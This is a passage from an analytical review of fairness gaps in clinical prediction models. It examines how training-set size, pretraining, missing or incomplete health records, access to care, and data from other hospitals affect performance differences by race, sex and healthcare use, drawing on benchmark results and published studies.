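Only b and the weights w₁ to w_k come from the labelled records. Fine-tuning would also adjust the foundation model. *FoMoH* avoided it because it takes much more time and computing power, according to the notes with a copy of the code.

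There was good reason to expect pretraining to help when labels are scarce. *A multi center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* tested a pretrained model on eight prediction tasks at a Toronto children's hospital and in the Boston database. After further pretraining on local records, the model needed less than 1% of the labelled examples to match a conventional tree-based model trained on all of them. That result is for all patients together. The Columbia benchmark also measured how performance differed between groups.

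### Performance fell but the average gap did not move

The benchmark varied the number of labelled records from 100,000 down to 100. These are the average results at Columbia for MOTOR and the conventional baseline:

| | Large training set | Small training set |
|---|---|---|
| MOTOR, AUROC | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Baseline, AUROC | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| MOTOR, ECE | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Baseline, ECE | 0.01 | 0.04 |
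| MOTOR, average group gap in AUROC | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Baseline, average group gap in AUROC | 0.14 | 0.13 |

MOTOR ranked patients better than the baseline at both training-set sizes, and its advantage grew from 0.03 to 0.06 when there were fewer labels. Its average group gap was less than half the baseline's at both sizes.

With little data, MOTOR did worse only on calibration. A likely reason is that the logistic regression has many weights to estimate. If a foundation model represents each patient with 768 numbers, a common size, the regression has 769 weights. With 100 records, it can fit the training patients perfectly, and only shrinkage keeps its predictions from becoming extreme. The notes describe fivefold cross-validation, in which the program fits the model on four-fifths of the training records and checks it on the rest, five times over. With 100 records, each check uses only 20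 patients, too few to show reliably how much shrinkage the model needs.

The baseline's lower ECE is weak evidence that it is the better model, because a model that predicts the same risk for everyone can have an ECE close to zero. The baseline's AUROC of 0.63 suggests that it had learned little about who was at higher risk. MOTOR's ECE is still too high for many clinical decisions. Its average error of 8 percentage points is larger than the 7.5% risk threshold at which American doctors consider statins.

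The steady gaps look less reassuring next to the fall in AUROC. MOTOR's advantage over chance (an AUROC of 0.5) shrank from 0.29 to 0.19 while its gap stayed at 0.06, so the gap grew from about a fifth of that advantage to almost a third. For the baseline, the gap grew from about half of the advantage to all of it. If two groups of equal size had AUROCs 0.13 apart and averaging 0.63, one would be about 0.70 and the other about 0.56, which is little better than chance.

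### Which explanation fits

The average racial gap did not grow when the training set was cut a thousandfold, the largest cut in the benchmark. If the models had learned about each group mainly from that group's own records, the gap should have widened greatly. In the worked example of that theory, a hundredfold cut made the gap ten times as large.

The results fit shared learning better. A set of 100 records contains very little information about any one racial group. Race is missing for 61.7% of Columbia patients, so about 38 of the 100 would have a recorded race. If a quarter of those were Black, about ten patients would be recorded as Black, and perhaps one of them would have an outcome that affects 10% of people. Nearly everything a model learned from such a set would have to apply to all groups.

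But shared learning alone doesn't explain why the gaps did not narrow as the AUROCs moved towards 0.5. If the gaps had shrunk in proportion to each model's margin above 0.5, MOTOR's would have fallen from 0.06 to about 0.04 and the baseline's from 0.14 to about 0.07. Both gaps were larger than that, especially the baseline's. Some groups may therefore have lost more discrimination than others, and the overall fall in AUROC may have hidden the difference.

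Chance differences could also have kept the measured gaps from shrinking, because an AUROC of 0.69 is harder to measure precisely than one of 0.79. For a test group with 100 cases and many more patients without the outcome, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.030 at an AUROC of 0.69 and 0.027 at 0.79. This adds a little to the expected gap, but probably not enough to account for the baseline's gap.

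In theory, losing training records should also widen the racial gap more than the gap between men and women. The average gap combines all three comparisons, so testing this requires a separate curve for each.

### What an average gap can hide

Suppose the gaps are 0.03 by race, 0.03 by sex and 0.12 by utilisation with a large training set, and 0.09, 0.03 and 0.06 with a small one. The average gap is 0.06 in both cases, although the racial gap has tripled.

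The average doesn't show how much the gap by race changed, because the other two gaps may have changed too. Gaps by utilisation in particular could easily change, because patients with few recorded visits provide little data for a model. If the other two gaps had stayed exactly the same, the gap by race could have changed by less than 0.03, since two averages that both round to 0.06 differ by less than 0.01 and each gap counts for a third of the average.

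The baseline's figures are also hard to interpret because Pang and colleagues compare foundation models with four conventional models but do not make clear which of the four has the reported gap. The gaps of 0.14 and 0.13 might come from different models, and the model with the best AUROC might not be the one with the reported gap. MOTOR's figures are easier to interpret because they come from one model at both training-set sizes.

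Because of missing race data, the gap between Black and White patients in the whole hospital population could differ from the reported gap at any training-set size. If the team left out patients with no recorded race, the results by race cover fewer than two-fifths of the patients, who may have had more contact with the hospital than the rest. If it counted them as "Other", the comparison of Black patients with everyone else is mostly with people of unknown race, some of whom are Black.

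The benchmark's results also do not include calibration gaps by race, but the overall ECE sets a lower limit on the highest group ECE. When all groups use the same bins, the ECE for all patients cannot exceed the average of the groups' ECEs, weighted by group size. Since the overall ECE is 0.08, at least one racial group must have an ECE of 0.08 or more. A hospital that wanted to use the scores would need to know which group that is and whether the others have much lower ECEs.

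### Drawing 100 patients when the disease is rare

Some of the outcomes affect fewer than 1% of patients, and a logistic regression cannot learn anything from a sample without cases. At a rate of 1%, a random sample of 100 patients has a 37% chance of containing no cases (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At a rate of 0.5%, the chance is 61%.

Pang and colleagues do not say how they handled small training sets with few or no cases of a disease. One common solution is to select equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome. The calibration results suggest that they did not do this, or that they corrected the scores afterwards. Without correction, a model trained on a half-and-half sample would give typical patients risks of tens of percent for a disease that affects 1% of them, and the average ECE would be far above 0.08. They may have sampled in a way that guaranteed a few cases, or some tasks may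 have had no usable small training set. If tasks were missing at the smaller size, the averages at the two sizes would cover different diseases, and part of the fall in performance would come from that change.

The errors Pang and colleagues report come from a bootstrap of the test set, so they reflect only the choice of test patients. With 100 labelled records, the choice of training patients probably matters more. The notes with the code mention one fixed random seed for shuffling the records, which suggests a single training sample per task and size. A different 100 patients might have given a noticeably different gap for any one disease. Averaging over 14 tasks reduces this problem, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single task's result.

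Howard, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Personalised antimicrobial susceptibility testing with clinical prediction modelling informs appropriate antibiotic use*, did repeat the sampling. They used records from the Boston database, with one specimen from each of 26,458 patients, to predict whether each of 12 antibiotics would work against the bacteria in a patient's urine. They set aside 10% of the patients for a separate simulation and trained logistic regressions on random samples of 2% to 16% of the rest, drawing 100 samples at each size. The smallest samples had about 480 patients.

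Average AUROC fell most, by 0.074, for the combination drug piperacillin/tazobactam. This drug had the highest AUROC of any antibiotic, 0.86, when the model was trained on most of the data. Only about 5% of its specimens counted as resistant, so a sample of 480 would contain about 24 resistant ones. Its AUROC also varied most between samples, with a standard deviation of 0.022. If AUROC varies that much between samples of 480 patients, one sample of 100 is a weak basis for judging a gap of a few hundredths.

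Howard and colleagues compared accuracy by race only for the models trained on most of the data. Accuracy was lower for White patients than for all other patients combined for 11 of the 12 antibiotics. The largest difference was for meropenem, at 62% for White patients and 76% for the others. The exception was ampicillin, at 58% for White patients and 56% for the others. These figures use a 50% threshold, so they depend on how well the models rank patients, how well calibrated they are and how common resistance is in each group. The study shows that simple models can keep most of their accuracy when trained on few records, but the researchers did not compare those models by race, so it does not show whether accuracy holds up equally for every race.

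### Racial gaps with the full training set

With the full training set, the benchmark's racial gaps for 30-day readmission in the Boston database were between 0.052 and 0.066, slightly larger than most gaps in published audits. Each gap is the largest difference between one racial group and everyone else, so it may not involve Black patients.

Another model trained on the same database had almost no racial gap in predicting readmission. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.694 for 11,299 test cases from Black patients and 0.689 for 41,364 from White patients. The largest AUROC difference between any two of its five racial and ethnic groups was 0.011. The model missed 38.7% of readmissions in Black patients and 38.6% in White patients.

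Chance is unlikely to have hidden a large gap here. If a fifth of the cases ended in readmission, the margin of error on the AUROC for Black patients would be about 0.013 either way, or somewhat more because some patients probably appear several times. So predicting readmission from these records does not have to produce a racial gap of 0.05 or 0.06.

The difference between the two studies probably has more to do with which patients they include. The benchmark's readmission task requires at least two years of earlier records, which leaves smaller groups to compare. Its patients may also be sicker, since they had been in contact with the hospital for longer. Because two studies of the same outcome in the same database can differ this much, it is risky to draw strong conclusions from the racial gap on any single task.

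### Does pretraining itself narrow racial gaps?

MOTOR's average gap was 0.06, against 0.14 for the baseline, but the difference may not be due to pretraining, because the models differ in several other ways, including their structure and MOTOR's use of the order and timing of events. Shrinking the training set doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining either. Even with only 100 labelled records, MOTOR had already learned from millions of unlabelled ones, including those of many Black patients. A small hospital that used such a model would be in a similar position, but one that trained a model only on its own few records would not.

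A fairer test compares the same model with and without pretraining. Patel, An and Chen (2026), in *Are ECG Foundation Models Always Better?*, did this with electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They predicted heart failure in 187,694 patients who had high blood pressure or had had a heart attack. About 78% of the patients were White, 10% Black and 3% Asian. The first model had been pretrained on about 1.5 million unlabelled ECGs, and the researchers left it unchanged and trained only a small network on its outputs. They trained a second copy of the model from random weights. The third model, ResNet1D, was a much smaller network, also trained from random weights.

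The racial gap here is the largest difference in the concordance index between any two of the three groups:

| Model | Concordance index, all patients | Racial gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained foundation model | 0.791 | 0.028 |
| Same model from random weights | 0.789 | 0.055 |
| ResNet1D | 0.800 | 0.050 |

The pretrained model's racial gap was about half that of the copy trained from scratch, with almost the same overall performance. This is the most direct evidence that pretraining can narrow a racial gap. However, Patel and colleagues kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained all the weights of the other copy, and they acknowledge that this could also explain the difference. They also did not test whether the differences between the gaps were statistically significant.

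The improvement from 0.050 to 0.028 could be partly due to chance because the Asian group was small. About 400 Asian patients developed heart failure, so the margin of error on their concordance index is roughly 0.03 even with all ten rounds of testing combined, which is larger than the improvement. All three models were tested on the same patients, so some of the error would cancel out when comparing them, but probably not all of it.

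ResNet1D ranked patients better than either version of the foundation model within each racial group (White, Black and Asian). A hospital that chose the pretrained model for its smaller gap would therefore get worse predictions for all three groups. This is a clear reason to check performance within each group before comparing gaps.

All three models also did better for Black patients. Patel and colleagues suggest that the models had more pairs of patients to learn from in this group because heart failure was more common (16%, compared with 10% of White patients). That explanation is doubtful, since White patients still had about five times as many cases. A more varied mix of high-risk and low-risk patients could also raise the index for Black patients, as it seems to have done for the opioid models in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*.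 If so, part of the racial gap comes from the mix of patients, and a model with a smaller gap may simply be making less use of real differences in risk.

Pretraining can also improve performance for most groups without narrowing the gap between the best and worst. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, researchers pretrained chest X-ray models on artificial images and divided patients into eight groups by sex and race. Performance rose in seven groups in a Boston dataset and in all eight in a Stanford dataset. Yet the difference between the best and worst groups in the Boston data hardly changed on average. The researchers describe gains across all groups as reducing fairness gaps, but a gap shrinks only if the worst-served group gains more than the best-served one.

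The choice of pretraining patients may matter less than expected. *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* compares two models built with identical methods from 904,170 eye photographs each, one set from a British hospital and the other from a diabetes programme in Shanghai. The researchers found fairness gaps between age groups, but sex and ethnicity had minimal impact.

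Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, made many more comparisons, using chest X-rays. They pretrained 22 versions of an image model, some on 180,300 X-rays with the hospital's natural mix of patients and others on a smaller set with 5,576 images from each of five racial categories. The smaller set had less than a sixth as many images, so this also partly tests the effect of shrinking the pretraining data. They trained other versions on X-rays paired with doctors' reports, after removing words about race, sex and age from the reports or adding a sentence stating them. Like the Columbia team, they then used linear probing, with up to 100,000 labelled images for each model.

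None of these choices significantly changed the racial gap in AUROC in any of 364 paired comparisons. The 22 versions all started from a model pretrained on ordinary photographs, so they did not learn everything from the balanced set. But a network with entirely random weights also had no significant racial gap in AUROC in either the Boston or the Stanford data.

Pretraining may still have an effect, because the tests could easily miss a moderate gap. For the main set of models, a racial gap in AUROC typically had to exceed about 0.08 in the Boston data, or 0.065 in the Stanford data, to count as significant. Lotfinia and colleagues checked the test's sensitivity by adding random noise to one group's scores. When this produced a typical gap of 0.04, the test detected it in only 25% of cases, rising to 64% for a typical gap of 0.08. The test could therefore have missed an effect as large as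 the one in the ECG study, where the gap fell by 0.027.

Differences in false positive rates were much easier to detect, and pretraining did not remove them. Each model used one threshold for all patients. Averaged over the two hospitals, the typical difference between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates was 8.9 percentage points for models pretrained on the natural mix, 9.6 for those pretrained on the balanced set and 9.3 for the random network. In the Stanford data, Black patients most often had the fewest false positives but also the most missed findings, as one would expect if their scores were lower overall.

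Lotfinia and colleagues found the same contrast when they reanalysed nine published studies of medical images. At most one of 34 differences in AUROC between patient groups was statistically significant, compared with 36 of 49 differences in error rates. The Columbia benchmark's average gap uses AUROC alone, so it could stay at 0.06 even if a smaller training set changed how often the model missed Black patients at a given threshold.

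## How large are the gaps by sex and by use of healthcare?

In the Columbia benchmark, AUROC gaps by healthcare use were larger on average than gaps by race or sex. Missing records could cause a gap by healthcare use even if patients' true risks were the same. The evidence so far doesn't suggest that missing records explain much of the gap between Black and White patients.

### Three gaps in one experiment

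Jeanselme and colleagues report all three gaps for the same models and tasks. These are the AUROC gaps at Columbia with the full training set:

| Task and model | Sex | Race | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay over seven days, baseline | 0.101 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Stay over seven days, MOTOR | 0.058 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Death in hospital, baseline | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.077 |
| Death in hospital, MOTOR | 0.028 | 0.004 | 0.045 |
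| Readmission, baseline | 0.074 | 0.022 | 0.078 |
| Readmission, MOTOR | 0.068 | 0.006 | 0.053 |
| Average of all 14 tasks, baseline | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Average of all 14 tasks, MOTOR | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Average without the four rarest diseases, baseline | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Average without the four rarest diseases, MOTOR | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

For length of stay, the standard errors are about 0.005, so the order of the three gaps is unlikely to be due to chance. The order is less certain for death and readmission. The baseline's racial gap for death has a standard error of 0.023, so it could be zero or as large as the sex gap. For readmission, the baseline's gaps by sex and utilisation are nearly equal.

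Childbirth may explain part of the sex gap at Columbia. Most women who give birth in hospital go home within days and do not return within a month, so a model can easily rank them as low risk. According to the Columbia team, the Boston patients all arrived through the emergency department or intensive care, so they should include few births. The baseline's sex gap among the Boston patients was 0.046 for length of stay and only 0.008 for readmission. Nobody has tested this explanation, for example by excluding maternity stays.

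The Boston results also reverse the order of the gaps for readmission, with a racial gap of 0.058. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* reports the other readmission model trained on Boston data. Its largest AUROC gap was by type of insurance, at 0.030, compared with 0.011 by race. Which gap is largest therefore depends on the hospital, the patients selected and how researchers group them.

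The gaps for rare diseases are too noisy to rank. For coeliac disease, the baseline's racial gap was 0.419, far larger than its gaps between other patient groups. The baseline's Brier score of 0.001 for the disease implies that roughly one patient in 1,000 had it, or about 50 in a test set of at most 50,000. About 6% of Columbia patients are recorded as Black, so perhaps three of those 50 were. The published standard error of 0.065 comes from resampling the same few patients, so it greatly understates how much the gap could change with different patients. Coeliac disease and pancreatic cancer together account for almost half of the baseline's average racial gap.

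### What the utilisation measure captures

The Columbia team counted the days per year on which a patient had any recorded visit, diagnosis, procedure, observation or laboratory test, and divided patients into thirds by this count. This measure was not available for the Boston database, so they do not report utilisation gaps for it.

Very ill patients also see doctors often, so a high count does not necessarily mean good access to care. The team divided each patient's contact days by the years of observation, so someone whose only record is a five-day hospital stay could appear to have contact every day. This may be one reason the Columbia average is 118 days a year, compared with 29 at Stanford.

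The published gap also doesn't show whether patients with little contact with healthcare get the worst predictions. Patients in the highest third may be harder to rank because nearly all of them are seriously ill. Taking the largest of three differences slightly inflates the utilisation gap compared with the sex gap, which is a single difference.

MOTOR's average gap by healthcare use was less than half the baseline's. The baseline relies heavily on event counts, which tend to be higher for patients with more visits, whether or not they are sicker. MOTOR uses the order and timing of events, which may help distinguish illness from frequent healthcare use.

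### How a thin record misleads a model

Suppose that 1,000 patients get regular care and 1,000 get little care. In each group, 200 patients have high blood pressure and a 10% risk of a stroke, and the other 800 have a 2% risk, so each group will have 36 strokes. The records show high blood pressure for 180 of the 200 patients with regular care but only 100 of the 200 with little care. A model trained on both groups then goes wrong in three steps.

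1. **Predictors are missing.** The model can identify fewer high-risk patients in the group with little care. Its AUROC is 0.67 for patients with regular care and 0.59 for the others, although the true risks are the same.
2. **The model treats a missing diagnosis as good health.** It gives everyone without recorded high blood pressure a risk of 2.6%. The real figure is 2.2% for those with regular care and 2.9% for those with little, because more of the latter have undiagnosed high blood pressure.
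3. **Outcomes are missing too.** Suppose the hospital's records also miss half of the strokes in the group with little care, because other hospitals treated them. A model trained on these records predicts about 24 strokes in that group. The hospital sees only 18 and concludes that the model overestimates risk, when the true number is 36.

Predictors can be missing for several reasons. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (2022) gives the example of patients who have no annual check-up data because their insurance doesn't cover check-ups. According to *Bias in medical AI* (2024), poorer patients receive fewer diagnostic tests for some diseases and are more likely to use several institutions, which may keep separate records. *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients* (2026) notes that most American record systems do not capture care outside their own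 network. A patient can therefore see doctors often and still have a nearly empty record at one hospital. As a result, an absent diagnosis may mean either no disorder or care received elsewhere, according to *Electronic health records and stratified psychiatry* (2023).

Late diagnosis causes a further error. A model that predicts new cases of diabetes must start with people who have no recorded diabetes, but some of them already have it. When a doctor later records the diagnosis, it appears in the data as a new case.

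### Does poor access make records and predictions worse?

The most direct evidence comes from *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024). Zink and colleagues studied 134,513 participants in All of Us, an American research programme that links health records to surveys. In the survey, 42.9% reported trouble affording care in the past year and 34.6% had delayed it. They compared these people with participants who reported neither problem, whom they describe as having standard care.

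For 29 of 37 conditions, people with poor access were significantly more likely to report a condition that their health record lacked. For example, records lacked 47% of self-reported hypertension cases in people with poor access and 41% in people with standard care. These differences are modest compared with how much is missing for everyone. After adjusting for the type of condition, poor access lowered the chance that a reported condition was in the record by 1 percentage point, or by 2 points when the researchers looked back only one year.

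Zink and colleagues predicted new diabetes diagnoses within two years in 52,046 people. The AUROC did not differ significantly by access to care, but at the chosen threshold the model identified 66.4% of new cases among people with standard care, 58.2% among those who had trouble affording care and 57.0% among those who had delayed care.

The published margins of error on these percentages are under 1 point, which looks far too narrow. Only 0.6% of participants received a diagnosis, so the standard-care group had about 140 cases, and the usual calculation gives a margin of around 8 points. Chance could therefore explain the gap. Age could also explain it, because people who had delayed care averaged 45 years old and those with standard care averaged 58, and younger people usually get lower diabetes scores.

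Adding participants' own reports of their conditions to the model raised detection among people who had trouble affording care from 58.2% to 69.4% and greatly reduced or removed the gaps. Adding an indicator of who had standard care helped much less. This difference supports the idea that missing diagnoses were part of the problem, although the AUROC gains were not statistically significant. Most hospitals don't have such self-reports.

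An earlier study found a much larger effect of incomplete records. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of electronic health records (EHR) data continuity*, compared health records from a network based in Florida with insurance claims, which show care from any provider that billed the insurer. They scored each patient's record by

continuity = ½ × (outpatient visits in record ÷ outpatient visits in claims + inpatient visits in record ÷ inpatient visits in claims)

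A score of at least 20% counted as high continuity. Huang and colleagues took 24,043 patients with type 2 diabetes, matched each to one without it, and trained models to tell them apart using earlier records. The AUROC depended strongly on whether the training and test patients had similar records:

| Training patients | Tested on high continuity | Tested on low continuity |
|---|---|---|
| High continuity | 0.90 | 0.57 |
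| Low continuity | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.86 | 0.79 |

Developers often exclude patients with incomplete records to get cleaner data. In this experiment, a model trained without these patients was almost useless for them. Training on both groups avoided most of the loss in performance.

### What remains of the racial gap?

Black patients in the United States report more trouble getting care than White patients. In the study by Zink and colleagues, 39.4% of Black participants had standard care, compared with 49.8% of White participants. This difference is too small for the model's gap by access to care to create a large gap by race. If the model finds 66% of cases among people with standard care and 58% among people without it, regardless of race, a 10-point difference in access changes the share of cases found by less than 1 point between Black and White patients.

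Black patients' records are sometimes more complete than White patients' records. In the Florida data, 34.5% of Black patients with diabetes had high continuity, compared with 19.5% of White patients. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be because the data include claims from Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. But even among Medicaid patients, the share was higher for Black patients.

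*Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program* (Yang, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) linked the electronic health records of 246,128 participants to their insurance claims from 2011 to 2021. It counted diagnoses, procedures and drugs in each month, and 59% of this activity fell in months when only one of the two sources had any. After adjustment for income, education, insurance and other characteristics, race had little influence on which source held more activity. Hispanic ethnicity, lower income and less education were each associated with more activity in claims relative to the health record.

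Yang and colleagues' adjustment could hide a racial difference that arises through income or education. Their comparison of health records with claims also cannot detect care that patients needed but never received. Uninsured patients had relatively more data in their health records than in claims, but probably only because they generate few claims.

The benchmark did not test whether a racial gap remains among patients with similar utilisation. The matched comparison in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* did not test this either, because the researchers had no measure of each patient's access to care. The nearest test is in the Florida study, which reports false positive rates by race separately for patients with high and low continuity. For models trained on both groups, these were:

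| Definition of diabetes | High continuity, Black and White | Low continuity, Black and White |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis codes only | 14% and 6% | 21% and 8% |
| Diagnosis and prescription | 4% and 6% | 5% and 10% |
| Diagnosis and blood test | 1% and 10% | 1% and 6% |

A racial gap remained among patients with similarly complete records, but its direction depended on how the researchers defined diabetes. Huang and colleagues write that false positives were consistently higher for Black patients, but here that is true only for the first definition. Their models also used race as a predictor, and they matched patients by age, sex and continuity but not by race, so the gaps may partly reflect how they chose their patients. Someone who rarely sees a doctor can still have a complete record, so continuity is not the same as use of healthcare.

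### Separate models for women and men

If a model works less well for one sex, one remedy is to train a separate model for each. Markus tested this on Dutch primary-care records in *Assessing sex-based fairness across patient-level prediction models* (2025). The models predicted hospital readmission within 30 days (44,938 patients) and dementia within five years (30,985 people aged 55 to 84). Markus used a quarter of the patients for testing and compared penalised logistic regression with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

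The shared models ranked patients by risk about equally well among women and among men, with AUROC differences of less than 0.02. Error rates differed more. For readmission, women had fewer false alarms and more missed cases than men, and the reverse was true for dementia. As in several of the racial audits, the models seem to have flagged one group more readily than the other.

Separate models did not help. These are the AUROCs for dementia:

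| Model | Women, shared | Women, separate | Men, shared | Men, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.838 | 0.837 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| XGBoost | 0.833 | 0.828 | 0.835 | 0.814 |

For readmission, the AUROC changed by no more than about 0.005 in either direction. The separate models also had larger differences in error rates between women and men, especially for dementia.

The separate models probably did slightly worse because each had roughly half the training data. Only 2.3% of the people in the dementia task developed dementia, so each separate model was trained on about 260 or 270 cases instead of more than 500. Performance dropped more for XGBoost than for logistic regression, as expected of a more flexible method. Chance could also explain these small drops, because the test set had only about 90 dementia cases of each sex.

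Sex gaps can also come from differences between patients that a separate model would not remove. However, *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* cites a study of acute kidney injury in which matching women and men on recorded characteristics did not reduce the gap.

### Gaps with fewer training records

The Columbia team plotted the gaps by sex, race and utilisation separately against the number of labelled records, with a curve for each task. For the small training set, they give exact figures only as an average, which barely changed at Columbia. The Boston average is more informative about race because it covers only race and sex. As the training set shrank, the Boston average fell from 0.13 to 0.11 for the baseline and rose from 0.04 to 0.05 for MOTOR.

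With the small training set, MOTOR's racial gap in Boston averaged at most about 0.11 over the six tasks. The racial and sex gaps together averaged 0.05, so the racial gap could have been that large only if the sex gap had disappeared. With the full training set, the racial gap averaged 0.044 and the sex gap 0.035. The average racial gap therefore can't have grown tenfold, as it does in the worked example where the model learns about each group only from that group's records, though the gap for a single disease could have.

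No such limit is available for the utilisation gap in Boston, and the studies of access and continuity did not vary training-set size. The clearest example of a sex gap that narrowed with more records is still Chen and colleagues' income predictions, which did not involve patients.

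## Does adding patient records narrow the gap?

More training records usually improve predictions for patients as a whole, but they don't reliably narrow the gap between Black and White patients. In experiments with intensive-care records, adding another hospital's data sometimes raised accuracy for Black patients and sometimes lowered it. Many of these changes could be due to chance, because the test sets contained few Black patients.

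"Adding data" can mean three different things. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 training records, 100 of them from Black patients. It could collect more of its own records, raise the share of Black patients without changing the total, or bring in records from another hospital where half of the patients are Black:

| Training set | Records | From Black patients | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
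| Plus 1,000 from the same hospital | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| Original size, with 100 White patients replaced by Black patients | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Plus 1,000 from the other hospital | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |

Bringing in another hospital's records changes the size and the racial mix together. It also brings in different habits of testing, treating and recording, so it is hard to tell which change made predictions for Black patients better or worse. (Adding a new type of data is another matter. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, found that adding laboratory results pushed patients who had none down alert lists.)

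### The case for collecting more

Researchers often attribute a racial gap to a shortage of Black patients' records, as Zheng and colleagues did with their pancreatic cancer model. *seeBias* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether a patient's heart will start beating again after a cardiac arrest. Its AUROC was lower for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients than for White patients. The researchers suggest that adding patients from underrepresented groups may help, but they did not test this. A group with a small share of the records does not always get worse predictions, as *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* showed with its opioid models.

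Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make a better argument because they first tried to get more out of the records they had. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* covers five prediction tasks, including predicting death in hospital for 212,140 Stanford patients, of whom 8,189 were Black. They tried balanced sampling, which draws equal numbers of patients from each racial group at every training step. This uses Black patients' records more often but adds no new ones.

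Pfohl and colleagues found that, with few exceptions, neither balanced sampling nor any other method they tried did better than ordinary training on all the records. One exception was the Stanford model for predicting death, where balanced sampling lowered the calibration error for Black patients from 0.0065 by 0.0035 (95% confidence interval 0.0005 to 0.0089). They concluded that further improvement may require more records or more informative ones. They inferred this because the other methods rarely helped, and did not collect new data to test it.

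Adding patient records may not narrow the gap. In the Columbia benchmark, the average gap between groups was about the same with 100,000 labelled records as with 100.

### Changing the racial mix

Researchers have to keep the size of the training set fixed to isolate the effect of its racial mix. Thomsen, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Racial disparities in continuous glucose monitoring-based 60-min glucose predictions*, using data from 101 White and 104 Black Americans with type 1 diabetes. Each participant wore a sensor that recorded glucose every 15 minutes. A neural network used an hour of readings to predict the glucose level an hour later.

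For each participant, the researchers built 11 training sets from 100 other people, ranging from all Black to all White in steps of 10 percentage points. They tested the model trained on each set on the participant's last week of readings. Going from an all-Black to an all-White training set lowered the typical error for White participants from 2.04 to 2.01 mmol/L and raised it for Black participants from 2.05 to 2.06. Neither change was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them, 0.04 mmol/L (0.01 to 0.08), was.

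The effect of the racial mix is clinically negligible. Prediction errors were about 0.48 mmol/L larger for children than for adults, a difference 12 times the effect of the racial mix. The share of predictions in each clinical risk category changed by at most about one percentage point across the 11 mixes.

When Thomsen and colleagues trained each model further on the participant's own earlier readings, the effect of the mix fell to 0.02 mmol/L and was no longer significant. The new interval (−0.01 to 0.05) still includes the original 0.04, so it does not rule out an unchanged effect, although they conclude that this step removed the disparity. The amount of personal data mattered more than the mix. Every 1,000 extra readings, or about ten days of wear, was associated with a 0.11 mmol/L lower error.

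Glucose prediction may be an easy case, because the last hour of readings contains much of the relevant information for any patient. In medical imaging, the demographic mix of the training data has sometimes mattered more. *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection* (2024) reports on models that learn what normal chest X-rays look like and flag unusual ones. Performance for a group rose linearly with its share of the training images, although the correlation was weaker for race (0.68) than for sex (0.98) or age (0.97).

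*An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation* (2025) reports on models that trace the outline of the prostate on scans. The models performed best for both Black and White patients when the training set had equal numbers of each. The only significant difference between the groups appeared when the training set had no Black patients. The test set had only 32 matched pairs of patients, so the researchers could easily have missed smaller differences.

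Balancing the groups by discarding White patients has worked less well. It did not remove the racial differences in Tripathi and colleagues' surgical models. In *Building a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Depression* (2025), the model's AUROC was about the same for Black (0.722) and White patients (0.726) and slightly lower for Hispanic patients (0.713). Removing White patients from the data did not fully close the gap for Hispanic patients, which was small enough to be due to chance.

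### Records from other hospitals

A hospital that has used all its own records can grow its training set only by looking elsewhere. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, argued that this can backfire. A larger training set reduces overfitting, but records from a different population pull the model away from the patients it is meant to serve. In the simplest version of their argument, the distance between the training set and those patients is an average:

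distance = (own records ÷ all records) × distance of own records + (outside records ÷ all records) × distance of outside records

If a hospital's own records have a distance of 0 and another hospital's have a distance of 0.2, adding 3,000 of the other's records to 1,000 of its own gives a distance of 0.15, the average weighted by number of records. Real measures of distance don't follow this average exactly, but Shen and colleagues prove that the distance still grows if the new source is different enough.

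One study tested the effect of adding training data by using census records to predict the incomes of people in South Dakota. Adding 12,000 Californians to 4,000 South Dakotans lowered a logistic regression's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points overall and by 3.5 points for the racial group with the lowest accuracy. Increasing the total from 4,000 to 16,000 while keeping the mix of the two states constant improved accuracy, including for the group with the lowest accuracy.

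In a separate experiment, they predicted deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals, using 1,500 training patients and 400 test patients from each. Adding one hospital's records raised the AUROC at a second hospital by 0.08 and lowered it at a third by 0.01. To predict which additions would help, they trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart. A model trained at one hospital tended to do worse at another when the classifier could more easily separate their records. The correlation was only −0.30, so how easily the records could be separated explains about a tenth of the variation in performance. It was still more useful than comparing the hospitals' racial mix or death rates, neither of which was significantly related to performance.

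At one hospital, adding patient records from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUROC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding records from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. The effects on racial gaps were inconsistent. Adding records from the three most similar hospitals cut the difference in accuracy between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy from 0.33 to 0.05 at one hospital, but raised it from 0.20 to 0.45 at another. At the hospital where the gap grew, 96% of patients were White. Its 400 test patients would include about seven Black patients, so a few individuals could account for the whole change.

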